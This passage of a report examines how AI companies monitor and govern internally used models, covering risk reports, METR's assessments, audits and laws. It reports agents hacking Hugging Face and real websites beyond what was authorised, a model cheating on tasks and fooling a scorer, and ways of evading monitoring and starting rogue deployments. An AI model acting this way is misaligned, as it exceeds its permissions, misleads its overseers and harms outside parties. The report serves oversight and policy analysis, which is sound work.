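| Copying its own weights to outside machines, or setting up a rogue deployment (agents running inside the company without human knowledge or permission) | Staff would probably detect and contain it before it did catastrophic harm |
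| Undermining research at another AI developer, or decisions in a major government | Outside use is less likely than internal use to lead to catastrophe, and safeguards would probably limit some of the harm |

Anthropic's first claim is that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to plan and act against their overseers without leaving evidence. Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. In its tests, the models were poor at reasoning without writing it down, at disguising their actions, and at choosing when to misbehave. If the claim is right, the absence of any sign of plotting is good evidence that the models aren't plotting.

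An invented example shows why the first claim matters. Suppose sabotage takes 60 separate actions and monitoring has a 5% chance of catching each one. If those chances are independent, the chance of catching at least one action is about 95%. But a model that could tell when nobody was monitoring it might carry out all 60 actions at those times, and the chance of catching it would then be close to zero.

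Anthropic's monitoring appears to have had large gaps that same summer. During one evaluation, its models had unintended internet access 141,006 times, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. thezvi points out that Anthropic found out only when it reviewed its records after OpenAI's disclosures. Open internet access should be easier to notice than a model hiding what it does.

Anthropic also disclosed in the risk report that for eleven months, until April 2026, its bioweapon filters had not covered contractors' conversations with its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* called this the most serious thing in the report. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the failure, but the company should have noticed it much sooner.

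Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment "low" in July 2026, up from "very low" in February. According to Axios, it attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from automated research was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

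thezvi had been sceptical of such reports but now thinks they contain a lot that Anthropic didn't have to reveal. His main objection is that dealing with eight imagined paths is weak evidence about the ones nobody imagined. He also thinks Anthropic concentrates too much on models that intend harm. That is a good criticism, because OpenAI's agents did most of their damage while trying to score well on a test.

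### What OpenAI changed after the break-in

OpenAI paused training twice in 2026. After the Hugging Face attack, it stopped reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release and moved staff to security, safety and alignment. By August 26, some research was slowly resuming, but the largest planned run was still on hold while OpenAI tried smaller ones. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again in late September, after further disclosures about its agents.

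OpenAI also announced new monitoring rules in August. Before the attack, automated monitors had read the agents' reasoning in many large training runs and in most of the staff's use of coding agents, but not in the evaluations that led to the break-in. The company now requires this monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or an evaluation. For models in the Astra family, which may reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks, the requirement covers every use of tools.

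Companies reported doing much less a year earlier. When the Future of Life Institute asked in 2025 about safeguards on broad internal use, two companies said they limited helpful-only models to staff with a research need, and one of them also kept logs of all internal use for at least 30 days. No company reported analysing all internal use for abnormal activity.

OpenAI is also separating its test machines from the internet and from one another, so that a single breach doesn't give access to the rest of its network. It is changing its training to reward models for recognizing that a task is broken, asking for clarification, or stopping. It will also train them to distrust instructions from agents with no authority to give them. In July, one agent had doubts about running unauthorized code on Hugging Face's servers but went ahead after another agent posted "GO" on the message board.

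For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The new rule makes stopping the default, unlike the on-call staff's decision on June 27. This is an improvement, but it will help only if the monitoring system ranks the right alerts as severe. OpenAI also promised clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve a restart.

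After the attack, OpenAI built a test of how often its models compromised infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. Two safeguards it already had, ChatGPT's standing instructions and the software that normally surrounds the models, could together cut the rate more than a hundredfold. Tests that require switching such safeguards off still need to run behind strong barriers.

### Anthropic's delay

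Anthropic, which had not had an incident on the scale of OpenAI's, delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay on November 30 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and said no incident had prompted it. Smaller-scale research continues.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the delay in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026) and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The effect is presumably small partly because Anthropic's researchers and its competitors keep working while the large run waits. The delay could still be worth much more than that if staff use it to fix weaknesses they would otherwise have carried into the next model.

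Amodei also announced that Anthropic would not release new frontier models to the general public until its filters against misuse improve. This protects the public from misuse, but it does not limit how the company uses the models internally.

The third measure, which applies directly to internal use, is an experiment in which Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. If the length of task that models can complete keeps doubling every four months, it grows by about 8% in 14 days, so the wait should not slow the company much. Before the model helps to build its successor, two weeks of closely monitored use on other work might reveal problems that a 24-hour review like the one for Mythos Preview would miss.

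### What an internal audit would add

Most large companies assign someone other than the people who run a safeguard to check that it works. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes how an AI developer could do this. Internal auditors examine a company's controls and report directly to its board, so the managers they are checking can't easily suppress their findings. They can also see more than most outsiders. Listed companies, banks and public bodies routinely have such auditors, but Gomez and colleagues say there is little evidence that checks of this breadth exist at frontier AI companies.

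Auditors could examine the models, the systems around them, or how the company makes decisions. Testing the models gives the most direct evidence of dangerous abilities, but it is expensive and the results go out of date quickly. Access controls, logs and lines of authority change more slowly, and ordinary auditing skills are more useful for checking them.

The failures of 2026 suggest that audits should start with systems and decisions. An auditor with no expertise in AI alignment could have checked whether Anthropic's filters covered every group of users, and might have found the gap for contractors within weeks. At OpenAI, such an auditor could have asked which evaluations had no monitoring, or followed a few old alerts to see who had heard about them.

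Gomez and colleagues discuss using outside specialists under an internal head of audit, which would let the company keep its most sensitive information with its own staff. Fully outside auditors would be more independent, but each additional person with access to model weights or unreleased research increases the risk of a leak. Frequent audits also take time from the safety staff who have to answer the auditors' questions.

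Anthropic commits to a roughly annual outside review of whether it has followed the main procedures in its policy. The review does not cover whether those procedures produce good results. Internal auditors could assess this, but they would depend on a board willing to act on their findings. Their reports would also normally stay inside the company, so an audit would help the board much more than the public.

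### Rules that companies can rewrite

Self-regulation has some advantages. OpenAI knew which training runs to stop and could stop them without waiting for a law. Within about five weeks of learning that its agents were responsible, it announced new rules for monitoring them. A regulator would have needed much of that time just to understand the systems. Anthropic's delay shows that a company will sometimes accept a setback before an accident forces it to.

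But the same company writes the rules, interprets them and bears the burden of following them. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. Some changes made the policy stricter. For example, Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request an outside review of a risk report, and committed to disclosing every redaction. Other changes loosened it or are hard to classify. In its history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that it once finished a set of evaluations three days late and then extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six. It said the shorter interval led to rushed, lower-quality tests.

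The threshold for automated research is a more important case. Anthropic would consider it crossed if models could replace all its researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation seemed to have doubled the pace of AI progress. On July 8, a week before the date its August risk report covers, Anthropic clarified the second condition. If AI greatly speeds up research but other sources of progress slow down, leaving the overall pace unchanged, the company will not count the threshold as crossed. The clarification is reasonable for a threshold meant to detect runaway acceleration. But crossing the threshold would oblige Anthropic to get an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report, so the company has an interest in how the threshold is defined.

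thezvi expects companies to change a threshold when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act cautiously when a model seems dangerous but hasn't crossed one. So far, he thinks, Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly made good decisions about what to release and when. He would still like them to honour a threshold when it seems silly, because otherwise it adds nothing to their judgement at the time.

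Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control. Even an honest company therefore has to rely on judgement while competitors are catching up and an expensive computing cluster sits idle. A company could make its promises more credible by applying any loosened threshold only to models it has not yet begun to train.

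## What have outside assessors been allowed to see?

Outsiders can check a company's judgement about its internal models only by using what the company shows them. Often that has been a brief look at one model shortly before release. In June 2026, for example, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks over a remote connection, and Anthropic supplied a little extra information. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model METR had tried could solve, and METR had too few harder tasks to find the limit of the model's abilities. METR concluded that the model probably could not fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this partly on the trend from earlier models and on what Anthropic told it.

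A test like this cannot show what a model has permission to do inside the company, or who is watching it. An assessor needs records and access to staff to learn that, which Anthropic began to provide in 2025. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on unredacted drafts, internal documents and staff's answers to questions. The following March, METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, including five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version.

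### Four companies in one assessment

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published on May 19, 2026, covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR assessed each company as a whole instead of a single model at its release. It asked whether the agents working inside these companies between February 16 and March 16 could have started a rogue deployment, and how well that deployment could have survived attempts to find it and shut it down.

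Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw chain of thought, the text a model writes as it works through a problem. The companies also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was going. METR wrote a private report for each company, and wrote the public version after each company decided which of its non-public facts METR could use.

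On February 24, in the middle of the assessment period, Anthropic's staff started using Mythos Preview, the best-known unreleased model of that spring. METR did not say whether it had tested that model, according to *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a podcast episode from the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours.

### Means, motive and opportunity

METR organized its findings under the same three headings that Delaney and colleagues use for human insiders.

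To judge whether agents had the means to start a rogue deployment, METR used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. Agents could finish software projects that would take an expert days or weeks, provided that progress was easy to check. They did much worse at strategy, stealth and predicting what an opponent would do. David Rein, a METR researcher, compiled 16 effective and 16 ineffective strategies for getting around Anthropic's monitoring. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic's best internal models did little better than chance at telling which strategies were effective. But an agent could get about as much computing power as the employee it worked for, run other agents on it, and hide this from anyone who didn't look closely. METR judged that this was enough for a small rogue deployment at any of the four companies.

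METR knew of no agent that had taken extreme steps to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios, but it found that agents often cheated to complete hard tasks. On one programming task that METR had deliberately made very hard, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts, though companies report far lower rates in ordinary testing. Another task required Opus 4.6 to use the older model GPT-3.5 through an account that had no credit left. Opus 4.6 noticed that the scorer would check only the output, and used a free model it found online instead. An agent that runs short of computing power halfway through a task has a similar reason to take more.

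To study opportunity, Rein spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a hostile model. He could disable or fool the monitoring with modest effort, and Anthropic fixed weaknesses as he found them. Rein had an advantage over a real model, though, because the monitors couldn't read his notes. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says they would have caught him almost immediately if they could. METR also found that no company's best model could do a long chain of reasoning without writing it down. Rein thought a hostile model might well get away with any one action, but would need to take many, and that Anthropic would catch it within days or at most weeks.

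Much therefore depends on whether the written reasoning faithfully reflects how the models reach their decisions. The companies told METR that they had not deliberately trained it to look readable. A model trained to write reassuring notes might learn to leave out the incriminating parts. METR had to take some of this on trust. If Mills's unnamed sources were right in November about models hiding their reasoning, the protection METR relied on most has since weakened.

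Overall, METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have made them highly robust. Agents could not have hidden a large deployment from an active company investigation or kept one running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected this to change substantially within months, and the report came out two months after the assessment period ended.

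The attack on Hugging Face in July was a partial test of these findings. The agents had the motive METR had described, though this was not strictly a rogue deployment because OpenAI had started them itself. They were also bad at hiding, and OpenAI's staff noticed them three times before the break-in. But METR's reassurance depended on a company investigating actively, and OpenAI did not connect the warnings until it was too late to prevent the attack.

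### What the companies could hold back

None of the four companies had the right to approve the public report. METR called this a meaningful improvement, because it had previously had to submit some reports for approval. The companies could still limit the report in other ways. Until a company approved the use of its non-public information, it could leave the project without anyone announcing that it had taken part. A company could also redact or anonymize facts about itself, and METR mentioned this only when it considered the missing facts highly relevant to its conclusions.

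METR admits that its need for good relations with the companies affected the work. It set a relatively high bar for challenging redactions, left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies on safety. METR still stands by its conclusions.

The silent exit is the most worrying of these terms because it could bias which companies appear. If a fifth company had joined and then left after reading an unfavourable private report, nobody outside would know. The reluctance to compare companies is also a drawback, because a lawmaker who reads that monitoring varied in quality cannot find out which company's was worst.

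In Britain, the law entitles a company's financial auditor to see its books and demand explanations from its staff. In the United States, a listed company that loses its auditor has to announce it. If similar rules covered AI companies, a developer could not quietly drop out of an assessment, and the assessor could report any refusal to hand over records. METR had no such powers in early 2026, and fewer than four companies might have taken part if it had insisted on tougher terms.

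### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic argued in its August 2026 risk report that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed that argument for METR. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so this was a fairly light review. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. METR made small changes in response to Anthropic's comments but did not alter any conclusion.

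The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put little weight on its safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if it existed.

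This agreement is therefore less reassuring than it sounds. A limit on ability lasts only until somebody trains a more capable model, whereas an effective safeguard may still work on the next one. Anthropic also relied on its models' limits when it argued that they had no strong covert capabilities, so its case will need new support as the models improve.

The internal version of the report included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one. After reading them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

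A critical review can lead a company to revise its case even if the reviewer cannot block anything. In May, METR (2026) found that the part about automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic planned changes to the text, and METR published an updated review alongside the original.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Anthropic went further in October 2026, when its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. The team has six members, according to 春夏冬's report for a Japanese news site, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026). They work on company computers in Anthropic's offices and can use almost the same internal tools as its own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto publication of their analysis, but it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings,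 according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

From August 12 to October 29, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, according to *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026). METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI accounted for most of the acceleration.

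METR also got to compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones, as Brinsa (2026) describes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In its public risk report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research significantly but had not yet doubled its pace. In the private version, its central estimate of the speed-up was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording was accurate, but readers could not have known from it how close Anthropic was to a doubling, the point at which it would treat its threshold for automated research as crossed.

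Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind these conclusions, but METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly where the gaps are. This improves on the *Frontier Risk Report*, in which METR noted redactions only when it thought they mattered a great deal.

The redactions led to a dispute with the British Parliament. On November 27 Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee responsible for business and science, asked Anthropic for the full version. Two letters followed on December 4, both titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. In the first, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused, saying the missing material was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". In the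 second, Byrne (2026) asked for a confidential copy by December 11.

White's reason is a strong argument against publication, since a detailed account of how to speed up AI research would help everyone else do it. It is a weaker argument against giving a committee a confidential copy. Anthropic could still object that a committee may leak the document or have nowhere secure to keep it, but White raised neither point in the letter.

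Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, argued a few weeks before the assessment ended that outside investigators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. She thinks companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify cleanly, so the investigator's job is closer to science than to auditing. Publishing the evidence would let other scientists challenge the conclusions and judge the investigators' competence. It would also help competing developers learn from one another's safety work, which they find hard to share privately. At Anthropic, METR saw far more than before but could publish little of the best evidence, so outsiders had to trust its judgement, which Cotra had wanted to avoid.

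The access was still valuable, partly because a company has to search its own records before it can hand them over. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, Anthropic's staff found a set that their earlier search for break-ins had missed. It contained a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had gained unauthorized access to a real outside system in January. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious as these four.

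### How independent is METR?

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed putting outside assessors inside AI companies and compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place in banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison, arguing that Anthropic can end METR's access at any time and that METR has too few staff and no authority over the company. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would normally have to step aside.

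The point about authority is the most serious, because an AI company can send its assessors away, which a bank cannot do to its supervisor. Personal ties are also a problem, but they are hard to avoid while so few people have the expertise and many of them have worked or trained together. METR's published record counts in its favour. It told Anthropic that one report was inadequate, and said publicly that Anthropic's models may already have crossed one of the company's own warning thresholds. However, this record shows only how METR behaves when a company lets it publish.

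More assessors would make each one easier to replace and less anxious about losing a relationship. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess.

Every additional assessor is also another place from which secrets could leak. METR (2026) reported two security incidents that year. In March, attackers stole a key that let them use public models at METR's expense, and in May others probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive. But it is an obvious target because it holds confidential material from four rival AI companies, and it has far less money to spend on security than they do.

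### What companies could disclose

Assessors have so far negotiated their access case by case. Charnock and colleagues propose a standard list, divided into four categories, of what developers should disclose about internally deployed models. Disclosure in each category carries some risk for the company. To reduce it, they suggest that companies publish a summary and give the details only to regulators or trusted assessors.

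| Category | Examples of what to disclose | Risk to the company | Public | Confidential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models relate to public ones; benchmark scores; share of internal computing they use | Rivals learn about research strategy or a new training run, and may speed up their own work | Summaries of computing use; model families after a short delay | Raw computing figures; model families at first |
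| Usage | Which tasks models do; how long they work without supervision; share of training-pipeline changes that experts review | Rivals copy ways of working; the press or regulators object to high autonomy | A general list of tasks | The particular pipelines and the degree of autonomy |
| Safety mitigations | Monitoring and controls; how the company has tested them; results of misalignment tests | Attackers, or a misaligned model, learn where the defences are weak | Alignment methods; a general account of safeguards | Details of monitors, filters and security |
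| Governance | Banned uses; who has access; how staff report problems | Weak procedures embarrass the company; rivals use them to excuse their own | Main rules and procedures | Which employees have access; audit details |

Disclosing details of safety mitigations carries the greatest security risk, while the commercial risk is highest for capabilities and usage. Charnock and colleagues also worry that if companies had to publish their governance failings, some would stop looking for them. That is a reason to let assessors see such findings in confidence first.

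They suggest a new report every 90 days, or sooner if a company's use of internal models changes significantly. If a company won't answer everything, they pick out four items: which worrying behaviours it monitors and how it would respond, how its internal models differ in ability from its public ones, what safety measures it uses, and how much of the training pipeline human experts review.

These are sensible priorities, but a summary can omit important facts. In June 2026, OpenAI could truthfully have reported that it monitored many large training runs without mentioning that evaluations like the one behind the Hugging Face attack went unmonitored. Charnock and colleagues accept that outsiders may be unable to verify a report, but think companies have little incentive to mislead because regulators could later use the written record against them. The two versions of Anthropic's estimate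 suggest a subtler problem, which is that a company can choose whichever of two accurate descriptions is more favorable to it.

### What government testers have seen

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also test models for developers. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic and OpenAI gave both of them non-public versions of the filters that block harmful requests. Government testers found several ways around them, and the companies used the results to strengthen the filters.

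AISI has also tested Mythos 5, which the public cannot use. It gave the model a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with the cybersecurity filters switched off. AISI deliberately left the internet connected, as was its standard practice. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organizations. AISI published its own account on August 4 and no longer leaves the internet connected by default.

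An outside tester can therefore cause the same sort of accident as a developer. But AISI published the incident itself. A government institute also doesn't need a developer's goodwill to survive, although it may still need it to get access to the next model.

These tests covered models and filters, a much narrower subject than the one METR studied. They did not examine agents' permissions inside a company or whether staff act on warnings. The institutes may also come to a model late, as the US government reportedly did with Mythos. In September the same British committee invited four developers to give evidence. Its proposed questions, published in UK Parliament's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026), include whether companies should decide for themselves which models are powerful enough to need independent testing.

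### What employees know that assessors don't

Outside assessors see what they ask for, usually from an agreed period, but an employee may know of something else they should request. When OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood after the Hugging Face attack, it set a review period that began on June 26. A month before that date, an internal team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. Anyone on that team could have told the reviewers that the period started too late.

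Employees also know things that are not in the company's records. They hear why a manager dismissed a warning, and they notice when the company shortens a safety test to meet a deadline. They may know of an internal model that is missing from the list the company gave its assessor. Rein could find weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring by attacking it, but he could not have learned from testing whether someone had reported the same weaknesses months earlier and been ignored.

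But an employee sees only part of a company and may misunderstand the rest. Proving a claim can mean taking confidential documents, and employees may fear losing their jobs for it. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling information. Anonymous reports reduce that risk but are hard to check. When Mills's sources said that the strongest models were difficult or impossible to contain, readers could not tell whether this described one bad test or many.

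Employees can point an assessor with good access to a problem the assessor would not have thought of, and the assessor can then examine the model or the logs without exposing whoever raised it. Charnock and colleagues want companies to disclose their internal reporting channels and whistleblower protections, and note that OpenAI has published a policy on how staff can raise concerns. A channel that ends with management will not help if management is the problem. Companies that already have assessors on site could give staff written permission to speak to them privately, on any subject and without telling a manager.

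## Which laws reach a model that is never released?

METR can work inside an AI company only with the company's permission. A law could remove the need for permission, but lawmakers have mostly written AI laws around a company offering a model to others. Several of these laws also apply to internal use, though the duties are usually weaker or harder to interpret.

### Three gaps

In January 2026, Kwon and Casper compared the European Union's AI Act (with its Code of Practice), California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and a bill in the US Senate. All four borrow from product regulation, in which most of a manufacturer's legal duties begin when it sells the product. Kwon and Casper argue that this approach leaves three gaps when a company uses a model internally.

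One gap is that a law's scope may be unclear. It may attach duties to "deployment" without specifying whether that includes internal use, or exempt research without defining where research ends. For example, a model that writes training code for its successor is doing both research and the company's everyday work.

Another gap comes from checking compliance at fixed points. A company might assess an internal model in January, then retrain it daily and connect it to new tools throughout February. By March the model may be much more capable, but the company would owe no new disclosure if it had judged each change too small to matter.

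The remaining gap is that only the company has information about an internal model. Regulators can learn about a public model from the users, researchers and competitors who examine it, but nobody outside the company examines an internal one. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in which a regulator must show that a law covers a model before demanding documents about it, but needs those documents to show that the law applies. The problem is less severe for the best-known developers, since no regulator needs documents to know that OpenAI trains frontier models, but the regulator may still not know that a particular model exists.

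The main measures, including two that are still only bills, compare as follows.

| Measure | Status | When it covers an internal model | Main duties and deadlines | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Training took more than 10^26 operations; most internal-use duties apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million | Safety framework; risk summaries every three months or on another schedule; incident reports within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Office of Emergency Services; for 24-hour reports, a suitable authority such as the police | $1 million per violation |
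| New York's RAISE Act | Starts January 1, 2027 | As in California, if the model has a link to New York | As in California, but incident reports within 72 hours; registration | Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | In force | Disputed | Risk assessment throughout the model's life; reports of serious incidents, within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach | The EU's AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
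| June 2026 executive order | In force, voluntary | Only if the company plans a release | Government access up to 30 days before release | US government | None |
| US export controls | Used on two models in June 2026 | When the government restricts the model | No access for foreign nationals | Commerce Department | Civil and criminal penalties |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill | Under rules still to be written | Ability to slow or stop a model; obeying shutdown orders | Department of Homeland Security | $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an order |
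| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Bill | If the developer builds it for use in interstate or foreign commerce | Code, data and weights on request | Department of Energy | No effective sanction unless the model leaves the company |

### California

California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025. *California SB 53* (State of California, 2025) defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it "deploys" such a model, which means making it available to a third party for use. Giving a model to outsiders mainly for evaluation does not count as deployment. This exception is sensible, because otherwise a company would take on new duties by inviting METR to test a model.

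A model can be deployed under SB 53 without being available to the public. Anthropic's partners received Mythos Preview for their own use, so if the model was above the compute threshold, Anthropic had to publish a transparency report. OpenAI never deployed the research prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack, so it did not have to publish one for that model.

The law covers internal models mainly through the safety framework, which any company with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow. The framework must describe how the company manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its oversight. It must also describe how the company protects the weights of unreleased models from insiders and outsiders. A risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion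 in damage, in a single incident.

This makes a company's promises enforceable, but the company still decides what to promise. It can loosen its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

The framework must also cover how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". Kwon and Casper point out that the law does not define "extensively". It could refer to the number of employees, the amount of computing, or how much the company relies on the results. For example, only a small number of OpenAI staff used the company's research prototype, but it powered most of the roughly 700 agents in the attack. Its use would seem limited if measured by headcount but extensive if measured by the number of agents.

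Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that the company sets and gives to the office in writing. The office must keep the summaries confidential, and the state's public records law does not apply to them. Kwon and Casper note that the office does not receive the underlying test results and cannot independently verify the summaries.

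A developer has 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the same office. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Only the state's attorney general can sue for penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. The cap equals 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to the penalties, and a far smaller share for the largest.

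From January 2027, the office will publish an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed. The office will anonymize and combine the figures, so the public may learn how many incidents occurred but not which company's model was involved.

### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, after amendments that brought it closer to California's law. According to the law firm Davis Polk (2026), the main differences are that New York's law requires faster incident reports, lets a state agency write further rules, and does not protect whistleblowers.

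The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a critical safety incident the same way California does. But its 72-hour reporting period can start before the company has decided that an incident occurred, once the company has learned enough facts to support a reasonable belief that one did. This makes it harder for a company to delay reporting by leaving an investigation open.

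New York also gives its regulator more say over the schedule for internal-use summaries. A company that wants a schedule other than every three months must get the state's agreement, whereas California only requires notice.

New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to register before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. Registration has opened, and on November 17 the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Companies must tell the state who owns them and whom to contact, but they do not have to list their internal models, which are harder to identify than the companies themselves. The law also covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, which could exclude a model used solely in California.

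Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, similarly based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

Federal rules could displace all of these state laws. California and New York can each accept a federal incident-reporting standard in place of their own if it is at least as strict, but Davis Polk found that no such standard existed. A December 2025 executive order also raised the possibility of federal lawsuits challenging state AI laws.

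### Who may report a problem?

SB 53 protects a "covered employee", defined as someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who was eligible and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

SB 53's whistleblower protections might not have covered a member of the OpenAI team that noticed agents exchanging messages in May. An engineer whose job was to keep training runs going could have seen the warning signs without being formally responsible for safety incidents. California's general whistleblower law still protects employees without that responsibility, including when they report a breach of SB 53, but it covers reports of suspected lawbreaking, and some of the most worrying events break no law.

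The company may not punish covered employees for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company about a catastrophic danger or a breach of SB 53. Journalists and private assessors such as METR are not on that list, so an employee who told METR to look at an earlier period of the company's records would need the company's permission or some other legal protection.

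Within those limits, SB 53's whistleblower protection is strong. If an employee shows that reporting a danger contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports a problem through it. These protections cover general-purpose models of any size, including those below the law's compute threshold.

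### Does the EU law begin at the market?

The AI Act's heaviest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk when training takes more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. A voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets out how companies can comply. Signatories agree to assess and reduce systemic risk throughout a model's life, including before it reaches the market.

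The disagreement is about which models the Act covers. On the narrow reading, its duties for a model begin when a company places the model on the European market. For general-purpose models, the article on scope mentions only "placing on the market", and a company that keeps a model to itself has not placed it on any market. The Act also excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or a system enters service.

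Matteo Pistillo of Apollo Research argues that internal use can bring a model under the EU AI Act, and Kwon and Casper largely adopt his reading. The Act covers AI systems that a company "puts into service", which includes supplying a system for the company's "own use". A model connected to tools and a company's codebase is arguably such a system. Recital 97, in the Act's explanatory introduction, says that when a developer builds its own model into a system and puts that system into service, the model should be treated as placed on the market. On this reading, the Act would cover most models that companies use internally for real work.

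There are good objections to this reading, though no court has settled the matter. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create duties. Recital 97 also exempts models used for purely internal processes, provided these are not essential to offering a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. Supporters of Apollo's reading could reply that training the next commercial model is essential to offering a product. That seems right for a model that does much of the company's research, but it is less convincing for one that only a few staff use in experiments. Even on the wider reading, the Act applies only if somebody uses the system in the EU, so a company might avoid it by letting only its American offices use the system.

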